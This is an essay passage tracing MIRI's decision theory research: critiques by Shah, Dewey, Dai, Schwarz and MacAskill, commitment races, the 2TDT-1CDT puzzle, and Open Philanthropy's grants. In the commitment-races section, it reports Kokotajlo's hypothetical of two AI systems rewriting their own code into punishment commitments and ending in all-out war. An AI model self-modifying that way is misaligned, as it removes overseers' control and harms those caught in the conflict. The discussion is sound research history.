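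### What decision theory has to do with a trained network

Someone who writes an algorithm like the one in Dai's 2009 proposal has to decide what counts as the result of an output, and CDT, EDT and UDT are competing answers. A developer who trains a neural network doesn't have to decide this. She chooses the network's structure, its training data and the score it should improve, and gradient descent sets its weights. The trained network may choose as if it followed one of these theories, even though nobody wrote the theory into its code. Researchers have since tested language models on Newcomb-like problems to see whether they do this.

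Commenters raised this point in 2018 under Rob Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory*, a forum post explaining why MIRI, where he worked, cared about the subject. The fullest objection came from a machine-learning researcher. He was almost certainly Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, since he referred readers to Shah's series on value learning for a longer version of his position. He claimed with some confidence that UDT and logical induction have little to do with understanding AlphaGo, which plays Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and with less confidence that the results of agent foundations would have just as little to do with the first powerful AI systems.

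Daniel Filan answered that older theories of the same kind had mattered a great deal. Causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory help explain how to build a game-playing system, even if nobody programs them in directly. Shah agreed that a theory of embedded agency might one day have a similar influence, but he would be surprised if that happened before powerful AI arrived, unless powerful AI was a long way off.

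Another commenter, gsastry, suggested two reasons why MIRI might expect its theories to fit advanced AI. The first is that an ideal reasoner might be like a Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine whose efficiency no real one can exceed. The second is that a capable agent should avoid a "money pump", a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it poorer. An agent that avoids money pumps behaves more like the ideal agent of decision theory.

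Shah accepted the reasoning about money pumps but thought it proved little. If a system's preferences are consistent, a well-known theorem lets an observer describe it as maximising the expected value of some utility function. But the function could be hopelessly complicated, and the system need not calculate expected values internally. Shah also doubted that researchers would find an ideal like the Carnot engine, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before somebody built powerful AI by other means.

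Shah also argued against prioritizing the work on grounds that did not depend on whether MIRI's theories were correct. If nobody can build powerful AI without agent foundations, delaying the work does little harm, because nobody can build the dangerous systems before the theory exists. The work is urgent only if developers can build powerful AI without it and the result is a catastrophe. In that case, Shah thought that aligning the developers' methods directly would be enough for the first systems, which he did not expect to be far more capable than people.

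Shah applied the same attitude to logical counterfactuals in *Alignment Newsletter 31* (2018). He was pessimistic about finding a "correct" one. People can consider acts they will not take, probably because they have learned causal models of the world, and an AI could do the same or learn from experience which ways of deciding tend to work. He thought such practical solutions "do not obviously fail as you scale up". He said he had not thought much about the topic, and he admitted that an agent with an ordinary causal model would struggle with Newcomb's problem. This weakness matters more for AI than for people, because developers can run thousands of copies of the same network, and each copy's choice is good evidence about what the others will do.

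### Dewey's assessment of MIRI's research

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and had spent years talking to MIRI's researchers. In July 2017 he published a long assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", a research area that included decision theory, logical uncertainty and related problems. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* had given the goal as learning to design agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, called this work one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

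Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, agreed with MIRI that existing theories, including CDT, were unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI should reason. He also agreed that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. He then gave rough probabilities for his doubts:

- 25% that the research would apply to advanced AI systems.
- 20% that it would significantly help developers build aligned AI, if it reached maturity and other alignment research stayed small.
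- 75% that other research was more promising.
- 10% that it would be very helpful once he allowed for that other research.

He thought the 10% was the figure that mattered for decisions. It does not follow from the other figures by any formula. He also warned that some of his claims were very likely wrong.

Dewey based the 25% figure mainly on a lack of precedents. He thought MIRI was looking for a complete set of axioms for good reasoning, and he had found no case in which anyone had used such a set to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he knew of no real system that it had made safer. He also worried that developers would have to approximate an ideal theory to use it,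 and that the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

Another reason for doubt was that few AI researchers had become advocates of the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. Based on their reviews and the views of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers, Dewey's team thought the research had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other technical work. MIRI's unusual writing style and position outside academia might explain some of the lack of enthusiasm, but Dewey thought they did not explain most of it, because the reviewers had generally understood the papers and some had found parts of them impressive.

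Dewey's low figures were for decision theory's application to AI, and he thought better of the theory itself. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI had made a very significant step forward in philosophical decision theory, a view he based mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied the work seriously. Few other philosophers had taken it up, and in this case he did blame social dynamics and poor communication.

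Dewey preferred research on what he called "learning to reason from humans", a broad version of Christiano's approach. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. The system would not need a perfect picture of what people want. Christiano had argued that even a vague understanding is enough to see that the user would not approve of being killed, and that a system which starts roughly right will keep asking and get closer to what people want. Dewey added that a system might learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting in them. He admitted that researchers had done very little work on any of this.

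Soares defended MIRI in the comments. He compared an early mistake in AI design to a small decision made in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language, who marked the end of a piece of text with a null character instead of storing its length. That decision was still a major source of security flaws decades later. As precedents he cited Bayes, Turing and Shannon, whose basic theories engineers use all the time. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already had. His examples show that abstract theory can become useful to engineers. But Dewey had asked for a complete description of ideal reasoning that somebody had used to find or prevent a fault in an AI system, and the examples do not quite meet that request.

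Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that he was already writing code, which made his mistakes easier to find, and that many of the problems he faced would also arise in MIRI's programme. Logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems much like those of machine learning.

Even if Dewey's probabilities were right, they did not imply that MIRI should stop. A reply to *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a forum summary of his assessment, quoted the "portfolio approach" to safety research, which holds that a line of work is worthwhile if it tests reasonable assumptions that no other group is testing, as MIRI's did. Dewey wanted enough of the research to continue that people would find out if it was more important than it looked, and he thought MIRI was about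 the right size for that.

### The growth of empirical research

Researchers who took this advice could already turn to empirical alignment research, which is safety research that trains, tests or inspects existing machine-learning systems. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five practical problems for this research, such as how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects while it pursues its goal. Christiano co-wrote the paper.

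MIRI had an agenda of this kind too. Taylor and colleagues (2016) described eight areas of research on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and insisted that a useful solution must still work on systems much more capable than any that existed then. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to an explanation of why its researchers and Christiano were taking different approaches. MIRI therefore knew about the alternative when it chose agent foundations.

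Several empirical methods grew after 2019. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the model to give answers that the second network rates highly. In interpretability research, researchers look inside a network to find the parts that produce a given behaviour. In safety evaluations, researchers put a model in staged situations and count how often it does something harmful. Researchers using these methods can learn from an experiment that an idea has failed and try another, but a theorist working on logical counterfactuals has no experiment to run.

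MIRI itself helped people enter this kind of work. In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a November 2019 question session, Shlegeris said he managed a programme of MIRI grants for people to study machine learning for three months, to ease their move into AI safety. His own technical research was part of MIRI's private programme. He also said that at least half the experts in the field would consider any given researcher's direction misguided. Training grants and a supply of concrete problems were more persuasive because newcomers could not simply follow expert opinion when choosing a direction.

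The chance to run experiments also drew in people who had started as theorists. Shard theory, which is unconnected with MIRI's decision theory, offers a parallel. It holds that training gives a network many small drives, each active in particular situations. One of its developers, who writes as TurnTrout, explained in March 2024, on *ricraz's Shortform*, why he had stopped extending it. He had burned out and felt that readers misunderstood him, but theoretical progress had also come to seem less important when he hadn't yet checked whether real networks contain such drives. He later found some evidence for them in a network trained to solve mazes.

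By 2026, supporters of the empirical approach could point to some success. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reported that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their behaviour. It also warned that the improvement was too small for the higher stakes that came with greater capability. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compared the work so far with the person-years spent on other large engineering problems, and guessed that alignment was 10% to 20% done. Its author had become more optimistic over the previous five years, largely because language models had not raised certain earlier concerns, but still did not expect the work to finish before superintelligent AI arrived. These are one person's impressions and another's rough estimate. They support the claim that testing and training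 can improve behaviour, but are far from showing that direct alignment would be sufficient, as Shah hoped.

Richard Ngo, who had worked on safety at leading AI companies, disputed that this was progress in safety. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he argued that "pragmatic alignment" had helped the three leading companies advance towards AGI, and that the distinction between making AI safer and making it more capable had lost most of its meaning. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him citing work on automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do safety research, as a leading example of work that closely resembles capabilities research. He also thought that safety researchers had given up some clarity about AGI to fit in with how machine-learning researchers think. If so, people left theory partly for social reasons, and the growth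 of empirical work is weaker evidence that it was a better use of researchers' time than theory.

The argument from deep learning explains newcomers' choices better than it explains the closure of MIRI's team, because MIRI's leaders turned to policy rather than to research on neural networks.

### MIRI's reply

Bensinger replied in 2018 that critics had mistaken the purpose of the work. He said MIRI studied counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination because they were gaps in the best available account of good reasoning, not to ensure that AI systems would be "decision-theoretic". He granted that people might build, by trial and error, an AI that reasons about probabilities without themselves understanding probability theory, much as evolution produced human beings. But they would be "flying blind", unable to predict which designs were promising or trace a fault to its cause. Soares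 had made the same point with an analogy to rocket engineers, whose daily work looks nothing like the discovery of gravity but is far easier if they already understand gravitation.

MIRI's defenders gave the same explanation in a 2026 forum discussion of why the institute had once given decision theory such priority. They said MIRI took the strange advice that CDT and EDT give in some cases as a sign that people misunderstand something basic about how decisions and optimisation work. In their view, it would be fine for an AI to learn good reasoning from its training, as long as the result was safe.

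Participants also revived a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky had gone further. He accepted that developers could plausibly use a CDT agent for a first, narrowly limited task. But he argued that they should still understand the more advanced theory, because a programmer who writes the most sophisticated program she can is not clever enough to debug it. He would trust someone who understood a complicated sorting method and chose a simpler one, but not someone who chose the simpler one because she couldn't understand anything more complicated.

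This answers the objection that a trained network has no decision rule to specify. If anything, developers need more help understanding a system whose rules they did not write. It is a much weaker reply to the argument about time, because decision theorists would still have to develop the theory early enough, and in a form that developers can apply to a neural network. Bensinger compares decision theory to probability theory, which was already developed, but decision theorists were still looking for an account of logical counterfactuals.

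Nor does it show that decision theory is the best place to look for understanding. Wei Dai's *On the purposes of decision theory research* listed several aims beyond building an AI, such as learning about the nature of rationality and strengthening the foundations of human reasoning. A commenter objected that most of these aims could justify many other kinds of research, including work on recognised AI safety problems that are just as philosophical and would be directly useful if solved. In the 2026 discussion, another critic accepted that people thinking about AI should know the basic points of decision theory, but saw no need to develop new theories for that purpose. A defender replied that clever people still disagree about those basic points and that nobody has stated them formally.

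The underlying disagreement is about whether a simple theory of intelligence exists. Readers took it up again in August 2026 in the comments on Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026). One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any theory would need absurd simplifications. Ngo replied that physics had looked too complicated before Newton, and biology before Darwin, and that people working in a field find it hard to tell whether it is messy or just not yet understood. He conceded that some fields do stay messy. Another commenter pointed out that only a few people had ever tried to find such a theory, while enormous effort had gone into deep learning.

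An early contributor to MIRI's theory of cooperation between programs saw little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the AI systems that companies were actually building. He considered agent foundations "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding.

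## The view that the theory itself stopped advancing

In September 2023, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT in 2009, wrote a short forum post listing seven open problems in this line of thinking. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of them, and most were "wide open". He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, for reasons that had little to do with deadlines or neural networks. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them.

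Dai suggested that MIRI had perhaps made a mistake by presenting FDT, which he regarded as its variant of UDT, as a clear advance, and that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had told them that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised. In the comments he decided that this criticism was probably unfair, because MIRI had sent him drafts of its papers and he didn't think he had objected at the time. UDT looked more like a clear advance in its early days. It seemed to deal with Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between copies and the puzzles about identical observers all at once, and nobody knew then how long the remaining problems would stay open.

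### Dai's seven problems

1. Selfish values. Most people care especially about what happens to themselves. If someone is about to be copied, she may want both copies to do well, but afterwards each copy will put itself first. UDT avoids this conflict only because Dai defined an agent's preferences over whole histories of the world, with nothing in them to mark which person is "me". Human values do seem to include such a marker.
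2. Commitment races. These are situations in which each agent gains by committing before the others, and so by thinking less first. Dai saw no clear way to make the most obvious remedy work.
3. Identical observers. Philosophers disagree about what somebody should believe when she cannot tell which of several identical observers she is. UDT turns this into a question about how much she cares about each of them. Dai asked whether that was right and where the preferences were supposed to come from. He also remarked that people do not have a great record of solving ethical problems.
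4. The "2TDT-1CDT" puzzle. In a population where most agents follow timeless or updateless decision theory, a few CDT agents can do better than the rest.
5. Game theory. A CDT agent can treat the other players' choices as independent of its own. An updateless agent has to ask how its reasoning is connected with theirs, and Dai found the resulting game theory more confusing than anything a CDT agent faces.
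6. Human beings. Because a UDT agent knows its own source code, it can treat the connection between its choice and another agent's as a mathematical problem. People have no such code to inspect. One reader replied that they reason this way anyway when they vote because democracy would fail if everybody stayed at home.
7. Logical counterfactuals. Besides the missing definition, Dai asked whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions once it was part of the theory.

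Kosoy disputed that the problems were "wide open" because she believed her own theory already pointed to answers to several of them. The 2TDT-1CDT puzzle and commitment races are worth examining because they involve agents that have to reason about each other, the kind of situation for which MIRI wanted a new theory.

### Why a CDT agent might not want to change

The simplest version of the puzzle has three agents. Two follow UDT and reason alike, and one follows CDT. Each agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a partner drawn at random from the other two, without knowing which. An agent scores 5 for betraying a partner who cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both betray, and 0 for cooperating with a partner who betrays.

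The CDT agent betrays, because that scores more whatever its partner does. Each UDT agent knows this. It also knows that the other UDT agent will reach the same decision as it does, and that it has an even chance of facing either partner:

- Cooperating: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5
- Betraying: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

So the UDT agents cooperate and expect to score 1.5 each. The CDT agent always meets a cooperator and scores 5. If it became a UDT agent, all three would cooperate and it would score only 3, so it has no reason to change. A lone UDT agent among two CDT agents would have no such advantage, because it would also betray and all three would score 1.

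The same thing happens in larger groups. If a fraction *p* of an agent's possible partners follow UDT, a UDT agent expects 3*p* from cooperating and 1 from betraying, so it cooperates whenever *p* is above a third. A CDT agent in that population expects 5*p* + (1 − *p*). When nine in ten partners follow UDT, a CDT agent expects 4.6 and a UDT agent expects 2.7.

Dai thought this undermined a major argument for UDT, that agents with other decision theories would want to become more like UDT agents. One commenter thought the puzzle was nothing special, because it is always an advantage if others believe your choice is tied to theirs and you know it isn't, just as it is an advantage to be able to cheat without getting caught. Dai answered a similar objection by pointing out that the CDT agent tricks nobody, since everyone knows it is in the population and how likely they are to meet it.

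A second commenter attributed the result to group size. If two groups each coordinate among their own members and care only about their own welfare, the larger group does best by cooperating and the smaller by betraying. Dai doubted that this described UDT agents, which do not care about one another and would exploit each other if they could do so without losing anything themselves. Kosoy compared the CDT agent to a rock in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Any sane driver swerves to avoid a rock, so the rock "beats" even an ideal decision theory. Dai replied that a rock doesn't have a decision theory, so its success raises no question about which theory to adopt.

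The puzzle depends on the agents being unable to recognise each other. If they could, the UDT agents would cooperate with each other and defect against the CDT agent. They would then expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 each, while the CDT agent would get 1 and have a good reason to change theories. MIRI was mainly interested in agents that can read or predict one another, so the puzzle is less damaging in that setting. It also doesn't show that the UDT agents choose badly, since they expect 1.5 from cooperating and would get only 1 from defecting. But it refutes the idea that UDT is the best theory to have whatever theories the other agents use.

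### Commitment races

Recognising other agents creates a different difficulty. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considered agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents will make a threat if they expect the victim to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash.

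Agents that can predict each other do not have to wait for a move, so they might not avoid that race by committing at the same moment or by never observing each other's moves. Suppose two programs must divide $10, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. Program A fixes a demand of $8 without examining program B. Program B examines A before fixing its own demand, finds the $8 demand, and concludes that it can get at most $2. It doesn't matter which program was written first or which runs on the faster computer. A wins because it committed at an earlier stage of its own reasoning, before it had learned anything about B. This is what Kokotajlo meant by saying that "first" and "later" do not refer to clock time.

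Each program therefore has a reason to commit before it thinks about the other. If both commit early and demand $8, neither gets anything. Both would do better if they both thought for longer, but either would lose if it alone did so.

Making agents updateless, so that they stick to their policies whatever they observe, does not clearly solve this problem. According to Kokotajlo, becoming updateless is "like making a bunch of commitments all at once", so agents have an incentive to do it as early as possible. Unlike an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, a real agent does not know every mathematical fact when it chooses its policy, so it has to decide how long to calculate first. If it stops early, it may bind itself to something foolish. If it continues, it may learn what other agents will do, and they may exploit it because they predicted that it would learn this.

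The obvious remedy is "logical updatelessness", in which the agent also sets aside what it has worked out by reasoning and judges its policies as it would have before it knew those things. But the agent still needs some reasoning to compare policies, so someone has to decide which of its conclusions it may use, which is the same choice as how long to think before committing.

Kokotajlo worried about what this could mean for advanced AI. In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anybody who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are mathematical rules for dividing gains fairly, but they can recommend different divisions. When the systems meet years later, they are locked into all-out war, although both had only meant to defend themselves.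 People rarely make such commitments, but an AI could make one by altering its own code. Kokotajlo was not certain this was a big problem, but a year later he called it one of the most important things to think about.

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a good solution to the commitment races problem, while Kokotajlo is less sure that one exists. Kokotajlo later suggested that an agent could refuse on principle to be exploited, and could avoid thinking in detail about hostile agents until it had adopted good rules for bargaining. A critic answered that an exploiter could likewise refuse on principle to lower its demands. Another researcher proposed a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, but acknowledged that the delay would lead to new races.

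In April 2025, the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent not simulate the other side until it had made its own commitment. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Within four days, its author had found a "potentially fatal flaw". The author still thought the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster, which is a much narrower claim.

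Kokotajlo has also considered the possibility that no simple algorithm like CDT, EDT or UDT performs well among many different agents that learn about each other over time. Ordinary people, with their messy mixture of habits, norms and ideas of fairness, might do better than the best such algorithm. He hoped this was false. If it is true, the theory stalled because the kind of answer researchers were looking for does not exist.

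### Schwarz's referee report

Academic philosophers could have brought more people and new ideas to these problems, but few worked on the theory. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, said in an interview that nobody had written up functional and updateless decision theory with the precision usual for causal and evidential decision theory. She was unsure whether they were genuine competitors to those theories or intriguing ideas that might one day lead to a competitor.

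Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round. He then published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, a woman faces ruin unless she makes a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz called this advice "insane" because it is too late for her to avoid being blackmailed. He conceded that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

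A defender replied in 2022 that the answer depends on how often the blackmailer is wrong. Suppose ruin would cost the victim $100,000, and the blackmailer has the same probability *e* of misjudging someone who would pay as someone who would refuse. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of *e* × $100,000, and a policy of paying has an expected cost of (1 − *e*) × $1. An FDT agent therefore refuses only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in 100,000 cases. Schwarz accepted that the error rate matters, but pointed out that a blackmailer could be reliable enough for his example to work.

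Schwarz's more technical objection concerned logical counterfactuals. An FDT agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer in some problem presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Its degrees of belief then break the ordinary laws of probability. Schwarz also asked what the agent should hold fixed under this supposition, and whether FDT's answers to other problems change too. If they do, an agent might choose an act in one problem because a different act would be useful in another.

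Demski thought logical induction largely answered the worry about probability, because it allows an agent to be uncertain about mathematical facts. But he acknowledged that researchers had so far used it to define only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT. He still considered specifying logical counterfactuals "a grave difficulty".

Schwarz suggested a simpler way to get some of FDT's benefits, which was to change what a CDT agent wants and leave its decision theory alone. An agent with enough pride would rather face ruin than give in to a blackmailer, and an agent that cares about its twin will cooperate with it. Such changes would not make the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought situations like that practically never arise. That may be true for people, but it is less safe to assume for software that somebody can copy and run in advance.

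He also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had overlooked similar theories by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. In his 2019 question session, Shlegeris guessed that such complaints were "completely legitimate", although philosophers' arguments against FDT had not persuaded him. He thought these critics were less interested than MIRI in which decision theory would have good results if built into an intelligent agent.

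*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, along with new counterexamples to CDT and EDT. Its publication shows that a version of the argument could meet the standards of academic philosophy, but it did not settle the disputes over what FDT recommends.

### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, gave a starker example in *A critique of functional decision theory* (September 2019). You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated your choice and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right one. Her failure rate was one in a trillion trillion. She wrote in a note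 that she had predicted "right".

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. By MacAskill's reading, an FDT agent takes the left box and burns. It compares the two policies by their expected costs, where *D* is the amount of money that would be as bad for it as burning to death:

- Take the left box even if it holds a bomb: *D* × 1/10²⁴
- Take the right box if the left one holds a bomb: about $100

The agent prefers the left box as long as *D* is less than about $10²⁶. If it valued its life at $10 million, it would take the box with the bomb to avoid any fee above $10⁻¹⁷. MacAskill thought this broke one of the most basic rules for any decision theory, that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the best one.

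Demski compared the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet at excellent odds. In the example, an agent that takes the left box will almost certainly never see a bomb. He holds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does from that starting point. By this standard, the FDT agent was unlucky. The position is consistent, but it will not persuade somebody who thinks the odds stop mattering once the bomb is visible.

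Dai found the example ambiguous. If the simulated person saw an empty left box, then anyone who sees a bomb knows she is the real person in the rare case where the predictor was wrong, and a UDT agent pays the $100. If the simulated person also saw a bomb, someone who sees one cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. A selfish person would still pay, because her choice makes no difference to her if she is only a simulation that is about to end. A UDT agent cannot reason this way, since its preferences have no marker for "me". Dai therefore thought a version of the objection worked if UDT was meant for humans, but he saw no need to give an AI selfish values.

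MacAskill's other objections bear more directly on whether FDT is a finished theory. A predictor might not simulate anyone, and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT agents would then apparently treat the connection as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. A defender could say that the prediction still depends on the agent's decision in the sense FDT requires, but nobody can check this without an account of logical counterfactuals. Until somebody supplies one, MacAskill argued, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a new decision theory. Demski agreed that FDT agents seemed to two-box more often than he would like, but was not sure they should one-box against such a weak predictor.

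MacAskill also doubted that there is any fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different things if it means "negative". An FDT agent needs to know whether it and the predictor run the same algorithm. Demski replied that he needed such facts anyway, for example to explain which physical processes can suffer, but he did not have an account of them.

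Defenders of FDT were still answering him in August 2025, when the forum post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* attributed much of the criticism to critics not seeing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. This point explains why an FDT agent acts as it does, but it does not answer the calculator objection, which is about how to tell when two systems compute the same function.

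### A theory of commitment

MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares had conflated the question of which act is right with the question of what sort of agent to be. He proposed separating the two and answering both with CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, betrayal may be the right act even though the right sort of agent to be is one who cooperates, for instance because others can recognise such agents and treat them better.

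A later forum proposal went further by reinterpreting FDT as "commitment theory", a subject distinct from decision theory. Almost everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance not to pay a blackmailer who predicts you well, if you can. The proposal recommends making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Someone who does this will act like an FDT agent. When she sees the bomb in MacAskill's thought experiment, she may still take the left box, but she doesn't have to claim that burning to death is the rational choice. She is keeping a commitment her past self made, accepting a tiny risk of burning to avoid a nearly certain cost.

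This makes the dispute with the philosophers much easier to understand, because they and MIRI may be answering different questions. One participant in the discussion after Shlegeris's session was sympathetic to CDT but did not think anybody should build an AI that always acts on it. However, the proposal does not solve the theoretical problems. Working out what it would have been good to commit to still requires logical counterfactuals when other agents reason in similar but not identical ways.

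It also recommends making the general commitment as soon as possible, which is the impulse that drives commitment races. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, but by 2019 he was glad he had not been able to bind himself.

### A dead end or a young subject?

Kosoy summarised Dai's post as saying that researchers had made no progress on these problems, were apparently at a dead end, and might have taken a wrong turn with UDT. Dai replied that this was a bit stronger than he would put it, "but basically yes". Kosoy thought that later work on her own programme had supported the intuition behind UDT, even if none of the early attempts to formalise it was correct. Dai was not ready to rely on a programme at such an early stage, and said that in his experience new problems tend to appear just when a philosophical question seems close to a solution. He admitted that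 he had once been badly wrong to be sceptical of a new idea, when he paid little attention to a message from Satoshi Nakamoto about Bitcoin.

That experience makes his turn to metaphilosophy easier to understand. If each answer in decision theory raises several more questions, it is reasonable to ask how anyone solves philosophical problems at all, and whether AI systems could learn to do it. But metaphilosophy may present the same difficulty. A participant in a discussion of commitment races observed that if decision theory has no simple and elegant solution, metaphilosophy is also less likely to have one.

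The seven problems are weak evidence that the whole approach was wrong. Some of them, such as how to handle selfish values, became visible because UDT was precise enough to test. Work on others continued. Martín Soto and Demski were already trying to formalise logical updatelessness when Dai wrote his post, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched basic tiling results for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

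Demski could say exactly what makes a UDT agent's policy optimal when one agent faces a known game with chance events, but not when a game has several players or when agents are uncertain about mathematical facts. MIRI wanted the theory largely for those harder cases, and by 2023 researchers had been thinking about them for over a decade. So "young subject" is a fair description of the number of questions still open, but it is too generous about these cases, which matter most for AI.

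The stall alone also does not explain why the work shrank after 2019. Kokotajlo found that people had been discussing commitment races since 2009, and MIRI had named logical counterfactuals as a major open problem while its research was still growing. Hard problems often attract researchers, but these problems probably became a reason to leave once people also believed that time was short or that they could make faster progress on something else.

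## The view that money and people ran short

Decision theory research depended on funding and on the handful of people who could do it. If funders withdrew, or if those people left for reasons of their own, the field would shrink even if everyone still believed in the research. This institutional explanation differs from the reasons MIRI, Christiano and Dai gave for leaving decision theory, which were all judgements about the research itself.

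If lack of money caused the decline, funding should have fallen before the work did. MIRI's largest institutional funder, Open Philanthropy, published its grants and some of its reasoning, and MIRI has to file yearly accounts, so the dates can be compared.

### Open Philanthropy's first grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in September 2016, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but Open Philanthropy decided against this because it had strong reservations about MIRI's research.

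Open Philanthropy had reviewed MIRI's research with unusual care. MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy, four of which had been written up as papers. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt), and two of them read each paper in detail, as did outside academics. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

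MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would not have time for enough discussion, and so would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the low marks are weak evidence about the quality of its work, but Open Philanthropy also had no good way to find out whether the work was better than it looked.

Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction addresses. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about computations like its own. None was about decision theory, so Open Philanthropy judged decision theory only as part of the wider agenda. Its advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if, within 20 years, developers used deep learning to build AI that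 could transform society.

Open Philanthropy still thought a grant was worthwhile, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about them longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also wanted more variety in the field and credited MIRI with explaining early on the problem of aligning AI with human values. It expected to renew the grant after a year. After two years, it would probably want a better case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other benefit.

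### Larger grants, similar doubts

The later grants were much larger:

| Date | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | General support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | General support |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | Retraining people for AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | General support |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | General support |

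*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) explains why Open Philanthropy first increased its support for MIRI. A machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding had written a very positive review of logical induction, and it had not previously found anyone of comparable standing so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical of the research, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

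Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), it was open to giving more if other donors gave enough to keep its share at or below half.

The 2018 grant, listed in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018), paid for stipends and guidance, probably through the retraining programme that Shlegeris managed.

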